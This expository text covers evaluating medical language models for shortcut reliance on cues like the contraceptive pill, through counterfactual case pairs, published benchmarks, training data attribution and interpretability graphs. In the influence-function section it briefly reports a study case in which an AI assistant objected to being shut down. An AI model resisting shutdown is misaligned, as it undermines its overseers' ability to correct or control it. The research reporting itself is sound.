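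Even a perfect count of a model's own training text wouldn't show whether the model uses the link. The Pythia and Mamba models were trained only on the Pile, yet their outputs often didn't match its counts. Testing whether a model relies on the pill to explain chest pain requires asking it about patients who differ only in whether they take the pill.

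## Testing whether a model relies on the association

A tester can check whether a model relies on the contraceptive pill to explain chest pain by giving it two descriptions of the same woman that differ only in whether she takes the pill, then comparing the answers. Two cases that differ in a single detail are called a counterfactual pair. A difference between the answers is easy to misread, because a good doctor would also slightly change their estimate of the likely cause on learning that the woman takes the pill.

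### Why exam scores do not reveal a shortcut

Current models answer most medical exam questions correctly. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a 193-question sample paper from a British exam for doctors training in internal medicine, submitting each question three times in each of two modes. The model answered 94.8% correctly in its fast mode and 97.2% in its slower reasoning mode. The pass mark has historically been about 62%.

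A model could score well on medical exams while relying on shortcuts, because exam writers usually mention the contraceptive pill as a clue. As an invented example, suppose that a large question bank contains 20 questions about a woman on the pill who has chest pain, and that embolism is the right answer to 18 of them. A model that always answers "embolism" gets 18 right, and one that weighs the symptoms properly might get all 20. That two-question difference would be hard to notice in the total score. The two models can be told apart only by questions where the pill suggests the wrong answer, and ordinary exams contain few of those.

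Reading a model's wrong answers gives weak evidence of whether it relies on an association. Two reviewers in the GPT-5.2 study classified the 46 errors by the first mistake in the model's explanation. They put 11 under availability bias, which means overestimating the likelihood of a diagnosis because it is familiar or probably over-represented in the training text. Linking the pill too strongly with embolism would be an error of this type. But the 11 errors came from only a handful of questions, and the reviewers inferred the bias from the explanations without examining the training text.

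*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) measured how five open models used each piece of evidence in a case. Ranking the models by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by how strongly they used evidence that supported the right diagnosis. A tester therefore has to measure reliance on a cue separately from accuracy.

### Building the pairs

A test for the pill needs to vary both the contraception and the clinical picture. With four kinds of contraception and two pictures, each base case has eight versions. All eight could begin like this:

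"A 29-year-old woman has had pain in the left side of her chest since yesterday. A pregnancy test is negative. For the past six months she has ..."

The sentence then ends in one of four ways: "used no contraception", "taken a combined pill", "taken a progestogen-only pill" or "had a copper coil". One of two descriptions follows:

- **Muscular:** She carried furniture upstairs the day before the pain began. Pressing on one rib reproduces it. She is not breathless, and her pulse and oxygen level are normal.
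- **Suggestive of embolism:** The pain came on suddenly and is worse when she breathes in. She is breathless, her pulse is 115, her oxygen level is low and her left calf is swollen.

Every version states the same age and sex because the word "pill" reveals both. If one version described only "a patient" and the other "a patient who takes the pill", the second would also indicate that the patient is a fairly young woman, and any difference in the answers could come from her sex. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not have mattered. When they changed only the sex, the models' lists of five likely diagnoses contained different items in 58% to 78% of cases, though random variation between runs probably accounts for some of this.

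The negative pregnancy test is there for a similar reason. A woman who uses no contraception is more likely to be pregnant, and pregnancy also raises the risk of clots. Without the test result, a model could reasonably give embolism a higher probability in the version with no contraception than in the one with a copper coil.

Writing "used no contraception" is also better than leaving the sentence out, because a missing detail doesn't mean the finding is absent. Liao and colleagues compared deleting a finding with replacing it by "not specified". Replacement reduced the number of suspicious effects per case from 1.38 to 0.15 for the model BioMistral, but made little difference for Qwen (2.38 and 2.17). Much of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence was therefore caused by the deletion.

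The copper coil is the most informative comparison. It contains no hormones, so it gives no reason to expect more clots, but it is also a contraceptive and appears on many of the same health pages as the pill. If mentioning the coil also makes a model favour embolism, the model is responding to the topic of contraception rather than to the risk from oestrogen.

### What should change and what should not

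The tester should write down the expected answers before running the test, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. The table gives the expected change from the version without contraception.

| Contraception | Muscular picture | Picture suggestive of embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pill | Embolism slightly more probable, strain still first | Embolism more probable, and first if it was not already |
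| Progestogen-only pill | Little or no change, strain still first | Embolism perhaps slightly more probable |
| Copper coil | No change | No change |

The advice should follow the same pattern. When the symptoms suggest a clot, a model should recommend emergency assessment in all four versions, including the one without contraception. When they suggest a muscular cause, it may reasonably mention the pill's clot risk and list symptoms that would need urgent care.

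The earlier calculation of odds gives the size of the expected changes. For the same clinical picture, a contraceptive that does not affect muscle strains should multiply the odds of embolism against strain by its rate ratio. Using the Danish ratios for venous clots, this multiplier is about 4.6 for combined pills and 1.8 for progestogen-only pills, and it should be about 1 for the coil. Suppose a strain is 200 times as likely as an embolism in a woman with the muscular picture who uses no contraception. In a woman with the same picture who takes a combined pill, a strain would still be about 43 times as likely.

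Taking the combined pill makes embolism the most likely diagnosis only if embolism was already at least 1/4.6, or 22%, as likely as a strain. In the muscular cases, it is far less likely than that. A model that changes its most likely diagnosis from strain to embolism when the pill is added therefore gives the pill too much weight, although the pill should raise the probability of embolism somewhat.

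### A worked analysis

In an invented example, a tester runs 200 muscular cases, each with and without the combined pill. Adding the pill changes the leading diagnosis to embolism in 30 pairs and away from embolism in 6. In the other 164, embolism leads in both versions or in neither.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed. If the pill made no difference, a changed pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so the two counts should be similar. With b changes towards embolism and c away from it, the statistic is:

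(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 6)² / 36 = 16

If the pill had no effect, the value would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time, and would reach 16 or more about 6 times in 100,000. The net shift is 24 of the 200 pairs, or 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18 points.

When few pairs change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. In the GPT-5.2 study, the reasoning mode did better on six questions and the fast mode on one. Seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly with a probability of 2 × (1 + 7) / 128 = 0.125, which is the P value that Diyasena and colleagues report. That analysis reduced the three attempts at each question to a majority verdict. An analysis that kept every attempt found a clearer advantage for the reasoning mode (P = 0.014). Running each version several times and keeping all the answers is therefore useful, as long as the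 analysis treats answers to the same case as related. Cases written from a shared template should also be treated as related, since 200 cases from ten templates contain less information than 200 separate ones.

In the invented example, mentioning the pill moves the model towards embolism in cases where embolism should not be the leading diagnosis. That conclusion depends on the cases clearly having a muscular cause, so doctors who have not seen the results should check the cases first. The 12-point shift is also a poor guide to how often real patients would get a wrong answer, because the tester chose the cases to expose the error.

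The result also does not show what about the added words caused the shift. Suppose that adding the copper coil moved 14 pairs towards embolism and 6 away. The statistic would be 64 / 20 = 3.2, just below the threshold of 3.84. This would not show that the model reacts to the pill but not to the coil, because a result so close to the threshold is weak evidence of no effect. The tester should compare the pill and coil versions of each case directly. Even a clear difference between them would not show that the model learned to link the pill with embolism from web pages that mention both.

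### Rewording as a baseline

Models sometimes change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning, so a different answer after a change to the patient's gender does not by itself show bias. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, 14.1% of the answers changed, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

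McNemar's test solves part of this problem, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel in b − c, whereas a flip rate counts them all. But rewording could also push answers in one direction, for example if longer descriptions make a model more likely to name a serious illness. The pill test therefore needs a control version in which the tester rewords the case without changing the contraception.

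The control should change about as many words as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the flip rate on one question, whether a patient could manage at home, rose from 6% to 14%. Naming a contraceptive changes only a few words, so comparing it with a complete rewrite could hide a real effect. As another control, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a family member came to the appointment.

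An earlier study had found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When it was repeated with matched paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant. All five involved exaggerated, emotional language and the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. Random variation between repeated runs was not a sufficient baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed effects larger than that variation, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing.

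These results do not prove that the models ignored gender. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and paraphrasing a medical case can accidentally change its meaning, which makes the paraphrasing baseline too high. The method did detect an effect in professional biographies, where changing a man to a woman lowered a model's odds of "professor" over "nurse" by more than paraphrasing did.

### Drug use inferred from alcohol and smoking

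*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines a medical shortcut that closely resembles the one suspected for the pill. Models had to classify a patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown from the social history in hospital notes. People who write about drug use often mention alcohol and smoking too, so a model might treat either as a sign of drug use.

The researchers measured the false-positive rate, the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model classified as current or past users. The table gives this rate for Llama 3.1 models on notes with and without recorded alcohol use. The gap is the difference between the two columns, in percentage points.

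| Model and method | Alcohol use recorded | No alcohol use recorded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |
| 8B, before further training | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
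| 8B, after training on similar notes | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.2 |

Each remedy reduced errors, and of the prompts, step-by-step reasoning reduced them most. But the gap is a better measure of whether the model still treats alcohol as a sign of drug use, and the examples and the warning barely changed it. The warning told the model never to infer one behaviour from another, but it made the model more cautious about all patients to a similar degree. The gap for smoking shrank more, from 31 points with instructions only to between 10 and 18 with the other prompts.

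Patients who drink differ in other ways from patients who don't, and their notes differ too, so the gap doesn't measure the shortcut alone. To test the cue directly, Sakib and colleagues removed the mentions of alcohol and ran the models again. The 70B model's false-positive rate on notes with alcohol use fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions therefore account for about 11 of the 37 points, unless the removal left other traces of drinking in the text. Other differences between the notes probably explain much of the rest. A test that only compared existing records of women on and off the pill would have the same problem.

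A low false-positive rate can also hide a new fault. A model that always answered "none" would have a false-positive rate of zero but miss every patient who used drugs. The pill test therefore includes cases in which embolism is likely.

### Details that should change the diagnosis

A model can also fail by ignoring a detail that matters. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution where it no longer fits.

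The team started from DDXPlus, a public collection of structured cases that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. They selected cases whose two leading diagnoses were within half a percentage point of each other and turned them into patient descriptions, which serve as the control cases. To make the trap version of each, an AI model replaced the details that favoured the first diagnosis with details that favoured the second and left the rest unchanged. The team kept a pair if at least two of three AI judges agreed with the new diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met their criteria.

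One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lungs. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. A baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

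The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model repeated the control diagnosis for the trap case, counting only pairs whose control case it diagnosed correctly. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of those pairs in which it diagnosed the trap case correctly. In the remaining pairs, it named a third disease.

| Model | Control correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate | Trap correct, given control correct |
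|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| ECR-Agent, using Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and two existing systems of cooperating models, and concluded that stronger models can be more susceptible. Their table only weakly supports this. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both diagnosed 29% of the traps correctly, and Claude's other answers more often named a third disease. The rates also cover different sets of pairs, because each model got different control cases right.

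The low scores also call for some caution, because the team deliberately chose cases with two almost equally likely diagnoses and left most of the original evidence in the trap. They also describe the errors as spurious correlations from training text, which they did not examine.

The researchers' remedy, ECR-Agent, makes a model check the evidence in stages. The model first lists up to five possible diagnoses and, separately, records each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for features that distinguish the candidates. Each diagnosis gains points for matching findings and loses points for conflicting findings or for expected findings that the case doesn't mention. Before answering, the model also looks at similar cases it solved earlier with corrections from GPT-5.

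With the checking procedure alone, Qwen3-32B's trap rate fell from 43.5% to 38.3%, and adding experience from earlier cases reduced it to 33.8%. But the overall gain came mostly from diagnosing more control cases correctly. Among pairs whose control case it diagnosed correctly, the share of traps it also solved rose only from 29% to 35%. The comparison with other models is also uneven, because only the agent had practised on 853 cases from the same collection.

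The agent also made a medical mistake about the 22-year-old man. It reached the intended answer partly by treating his earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. A past clot makes embolism more likely, but someone who has had a clot can still have a collapsed lung. An agent that made the same mistake with the pill would rule out a muscle strain in the woman because she takes it. A benchmark cannot reveal this error if the altered detail should change the diagnosis in every case.

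### Details that should not change it

In the preprint *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, with results from June 2026, Nadkarni and Omar tested the opposite failure in clinicians and recent models. They wrote 100 cases, each with and without one vivid detail, such as a journey, an occupation or a family history. The detail suggested a diagnosis that was possible but, in their judgement, less likely than the common one. Both versions had the same four answer options, and the researchers varied the order of the options.

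For example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended answer is a respiratory infection. The added detail is that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria.

Forty-seven clinicians, including medical students, each answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the cases. The table compares them with the models on those cases. The misleading answer is the one the added detail suggests.

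| Group | Misleading answer, no detail | Misleading answer, with detail | Correct, no detail | Correct, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The added detail also misled clinicians, but it affected the models far more, and every model chose the misleading answer more often than the clinicians did. The lowest rates were 53.6% for GPT-5.5 and 57.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, followed by about 70% for two open models from OpenAI and 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one seems to have published results from a similar test on models released since then.

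Across all 100 cases, the three strongest models chose the misleading answer 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it. This 28-point increase was smaller than the 59-point increase on the 21 shared cases.

The researchers also tried two other prompts. In one, they told the model to prioritise common causes and not to treat vivid details as decisive unless they materially changed the probability. In the other, they told it to avoid missing rare or serious illnesses. The table gives the share of misleading answers across all 100 cases.

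| Model | Neutral prompt, no detail | Neutral prompt, with detail | Common-causes prompt, with detail | Serious-illness prompt, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.6% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 48.0% | 24.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.3% | 53.2% | 32.8% | 84.8% |

With the common-causes prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 was as accurate with the added detail (75.0%) as without it (74.8%). This large improvement took only a few sentences, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge to discount the detail. But every added detail in the study was misleading by design, so a prompt that tells models to discount such details was almost certain to help. The same prompt might lead a model to miss a real embolism in a woman on the pill. A fair test would include cases like those in *MedEinst*, where the detail should decide the diagnosis.

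Two features of the study probably make the models look worse than they would in practice. Nadkarni and Omar switched off the models' reasoning modes so that all 22 answered under the same conditions. Step-by-step reasoning helped in the drug-use study, although DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models still had high trap rates in *MedEinst*. Nadkarni and Omar also asked only for the most probable diagnosis. If a man had a fever a week after returning from Nigeria, doctors would normally test him for malaria even if they thought a virus more likely. A model that names malaria first may therefore be giving the diagnosis that doctors should not miss, rather than the one it rates most likely. For the pill test, it is best to ask separately which diagnosis is most likely and which ones a doctor should rule out.

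### Four ways to read an answer

The tester must also decide what to record. The main options are token probabilities, ranked diagnoses, free text and stated reasoning, and they can give different results for the same pair.

**Token probabilities** are the most sensitive measure. The tester offers lettered options and records the probability that the model gives to each letter. Liao and colleagues use these to calculate a margin, which is the log probability of one diagnosis minus that of its closest competitor. With natural logarithms, the combined pill should raise the margin of embolism over strain by ln 4.6, or about 1.5. The progestogen-only pill should raise it by ln 1.8, or about 0.6, and the coil should leave it unchanged. In the muscular example above, the margin without contraception is ln(1/200), or −5.3, and the combined pill should raise it to about −3.8. If it rose to −1 instead,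 the model would have overreacted, even though it still rated strain as more likely.

Such changes may not show in the final answers. In the study of biographies, changing the gender lowered one model's log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The letter probabilities are not calibrated medical estimates, so a shift of exactly 1.5 would be a coincidence. Comparing the shifts for the pill, the coil and a rewording is more useful. One such score means little by itself. *Cross-Care*'s rankings, for example, hardly varied between diseases. Testers should also vary the order of the options, since models may favour a particular letter. Some developers, including Anthropic, do not provide the probabilities.

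A large shift also needs medical interpretation. Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, from cases of that disease. Qwen's margin fell by 9.5 but its diagnosis stayed the same, while BioMistral's margin fell by 6.1 and its diagnosis changed. Family history is relevant evidence, so any fault lies in how much weight the models gave it. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong effects in which findings together raised or lowered a margin. They judged 111 medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid effects came from a group involving absent or excluding findings. For example, a statement that the patient had not travelled recently made asthma more likely.

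**Ranked diagnoses** are available from any model. The tester asks for the five most likely diagnoses in order and records the position of embolism. In a muscular case, moving embolism from fifth to third place might be right, but moving it to first is an error. Ranks are coarser than probabilities, and the tester must specify whether to rank by likelihood or by danger. The McNemar example above uses only the first place, so it is simple but misses smaller changes.

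**Free text** is closest to what a patient sees. A model might rank strain first and still tell the woman that her pill is probably to blame, or rank embolism first and fail to tell her to seek help. Readers need to mark these points separately:

- whether the answer names the pill as the cause;
- which diagnosis it presents as most likely;
- how urgently it recommends care.

The readers should not know which version they are marking, but this is hard to arrange because many answers will mention the contraceptive. Marking also takes time and judgement, so free-text answers suit a smaller sample of the cases.

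**Stated reasoning** is the least reliable evidence of what influenced the model. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning behind errors in their trap cases, and experts checked a sample. In more than 35% of GPT-5's own errors, the reasoning left out the decisive detail. In others, it included the detail but analysed it too little, or contained an invented explanation of how the detail fit the wrong diagnosis. These categories can suggest what went wrong, but Diyasena and colleagues caution that a visible explanation may not represent the process that produced the answer.

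A model could write that the contraceptive pill is irrelevant but name embolism only in the versions of the case that mention it. It could also discuss the pill at length but give the same diagnosis when the pill is removed from the case. When the explanation and the paired answers conflict, the paired answers are better evidence of whether the pill changed the diagnosis.

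## Tracing an association to documents and internal features

Suppose a paired test shows that a model names pulmonary embolism too readily when a woman with chest pain takes the contraceptive pill. The test does not show which training documents led to this, or what happens inside the model between the word "pill" and the answer. Researchers look for the documents, a task called training data attribution, by matching text or estimating each document's influence. To study the model's internals, they identify features and draw attribution graphs. Nobody seems to have published either kind of analysis for the pill and chest pain.

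### Matching the words of an answer

OLMoTrace searches a model's training text for passages that the model's answer repeats word for word. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how they built it for the open OLMo models. The search covers all of a model's training text, including the examples used in later training. It has five steps:

1. **Find the longest matches.** For each position in the answer, the program looks up the text from that position onwards in a suffix array, the alphabetical index described earlier. The corpus passage with the longest identical beginning must be next to the place where the answer's text would fall in the list, so one search finds it. The program drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
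2. **Keep the long and unusual ones.** It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It combines overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that is higher when a document contains the rarer words of the question and answer.

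The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average score of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

OLMoTrace could show that a model's sentence about sudden chest pain is standard wording from leaflets. It is less useful for tracing the link between the pill and embolism, because it searches only for text that matches the answer, and the word "pill" is in the patient's question. It uses the question only to rank the documents it has found. If the answer were just "pulmonary embolism", the user would see ten random documents from the very large number that contain the phrase.

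Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In 2026, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested this on code by renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival at ranking the true source near the top. The same problem would arise if a model paraphrased a leaflet.

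Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The model could have learned the same phrase from other copies, or the same idea from pages that word it differently.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a document had appeared one more or one fewer time in the training text. Retraining the model for every document would be impractical, so these functions use only the existing model.

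The calculation needs a number that summarises the answer, called f here. For the pill, f could be the margin of embolism over muscle strain from the paired tests. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document z as:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the training penalty on the document. The formula has three parts:

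- **∇L(z, θ)** is a gradient, a list of how fast the penalty on the document would rise as each parameter increased. Training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- **H**, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average penalty over all the training text curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would damage predictions of other text and enlarges changes that would hardly affect them.
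- **∇f(θ)** lists how fast the margin would rise as each parameter increased. It converts the change in parameters into a change in the answer.

With N documents in the training text, one extra copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N.

In an invented model with two parameters, the document's gradient is (−3, −3), the curvature is 6 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and the margin's gradient is (2, 1). The document moves the parameters in proportion to 3/6 = 0.5 and 3/1 = 3, so its influence is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4. The second parameter contributes 3 of that 4 because the other documents constrain it less than the first. Without the Hessian, the result would be 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9, and the first parameter would contribute 6.

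The Hessian is the main obstacle for large models because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation, EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces one matrix of about a million rows with two of about 1,000 rows each.

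This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still needed a gradient for every document they considered, so they searched only a fraction of the training text. They also included only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed by compressing each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which they could store and reuse for every question. Their method, TrackStar, searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) in the training text of an 8-billion-parameter model. OLMoTrace searches a much larger text of 4.6 trillion tokens.

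The formula also assumes that training continued until the average penalty was as low as possible, but developers normally stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the estimates as the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model, not of retraining it from the start.

### Why a matching page may have little influence

A leaflet can match an answer exactly and still have little influence on it. If the model already predicts the leaflet almost perfectly, the leaflet's gradient is close to zero. And if the training text contains 5,000 copies, removing one will change the answer very little, even if removing them all would change it a lot.

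A page can also influence an answer without sharing its wording. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage, which a text search would not have found, came from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave.

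Passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A page that mentions chest pain before the pill might therefore contribute little to what a model writes after "pill", although a corpus count would include it.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 search on 5,415 facts. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the correct answer more probable when the finished model was trained on them for one more step. Some of these influential passages supported the answer only indirectly, for example by making a name or a type of answer more probable in general. Passages that stated the fact and passages that influenced the model overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

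Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates by retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and a second on the same text without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that named only one part. Among facts with enough support in the text, the first model got 20.5% right and the second still got 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, a model no longer trained on text about Warsaw could stop confusing it with Prague.

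The researchers then examined the ten most influential sentences for each of the 261 facts that only the first model knew. Of these sentences, 19% named both parts of the fact, while 66% named only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such fragments ranked high partly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short sentence a lot of weight. The method without a Hessian did worst of the three they tried.

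The pages that most influence an answer of "embolism" could therefore discuss embolism without mentioning contraception. The evidence comes from small models, with only one training run for each amount of text, so the proportions may differ in a large model.

Influence scores can also reflect the format of a text. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, lettered options and structured data, and compared the gradients by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. After a correction for noise, questions on different subjects in similar formats scored about 0.4, while questions on the same subject in dissimilar formats scored about 0. The study covers examples used in later training, not web pages, but Chang and colleagues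 found a similar problem with ordinary training text, where the top passages largely matched the question's template until the researchers corrected for it.

If a tester asked about the pill with lettered options, the top results might therefore be lettered exam questions about other subjects. To avoid this, the tester could calculate each page's influence on the embolism margin in the pill version of a case and subtract its influence in the copper coil version. Both versions have the same format, so most of the format's effect should cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of contrast between correct and incorrect sentences. It was essential for two of their four grammatical patterns but made little difference for facts.

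Researchers also disagree about how to judge these methods. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), some tests retrain models on random parts of the text and compare the results with the method's predictions, while others check whether the method ranks known supporting passages first. The tests have given conflicting results, and nobody can tell why because the tests differ in text, questions and task all at once.

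Small tests can also overstate how well a method works. An earlier method, TRAK, scored 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it about 300 wrong candidates for each fact, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 would mean that a supporting passage always came first.

A list of influential pages is therefore best treated as leads to check. The tester can read and classify the pages, as with the passages in a corpus count, then train the model for one more step on some of them to see whether the margin changes. The list does not show which pages a developer should add or delete. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, argues that explanation is the distinctive use of attribution, and that the examples with the most past influence are not necessarily the best ones for further training.

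### Features and attribution graphs

Even a complete list of influential documents would not explain how the model connects "pill" to "embolism" when it answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single unit in a layer, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret.

Researchers can train a transcoder, a second network that imitates one of the language model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at once. These units are called features, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept. A researcher labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

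In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released in 2024. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder that had 30 million features. The result, called a replacement model, was easier to study than the original.

The replacement is not exact, so for each prompt the researchers added error terms, which have no interpretation, to make up the difference. The researchers also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, so their method does not explain those patterns.

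An attribution graph is a diagram of how this replacement model processes one prompt. Each point is a feature, and each line shows how much one feature contributed to another or to the answer. The researchers removed minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped this two-step route. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

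The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how often it works.

### The pre-eclampsia case

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a short medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They asked Claude which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

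Claude's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, two signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Features for pre-eclampsia were active even though the prompt did not name it. The strongest inputs to these features came from pregnancy, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

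The researchers then suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia. The features for its symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an unstated diagnosis and that the model had an alternative diagnosis available. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was one brief case with textbook symptoms.

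The large contribution from pregnancy is not a fault, because pre-eclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy. Likewise, a strong line from "pill" to "embolism" in a graph would not by itself be an error, and a tester would have to know how strong the line should be to judge it.

In another of their cases, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the answer reflected how likely chest pain is in each condition or was affected by the danger of a heart attack. A graph of the pill case might also fail to show whether a model rates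 embolism as likely or merely as dangerous.

### Direct matches and chains of steps

*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to separate two routes to a diagnosis in Gemma2-2b, a small open model. Symptoms can activate the model's representation of the disease directly, which the paper calls pattern matching, or through intermediate medical concepts (multi-hop reasoning).

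The researchers trained the original model further on about 24,000 medical examples, changing only its feed-forward layers. Accuracy on a set of uncommon patient cases was 50.79% for the original model, 52.27% after this training, and 50.06% when they trained all the layers instead. These differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error.

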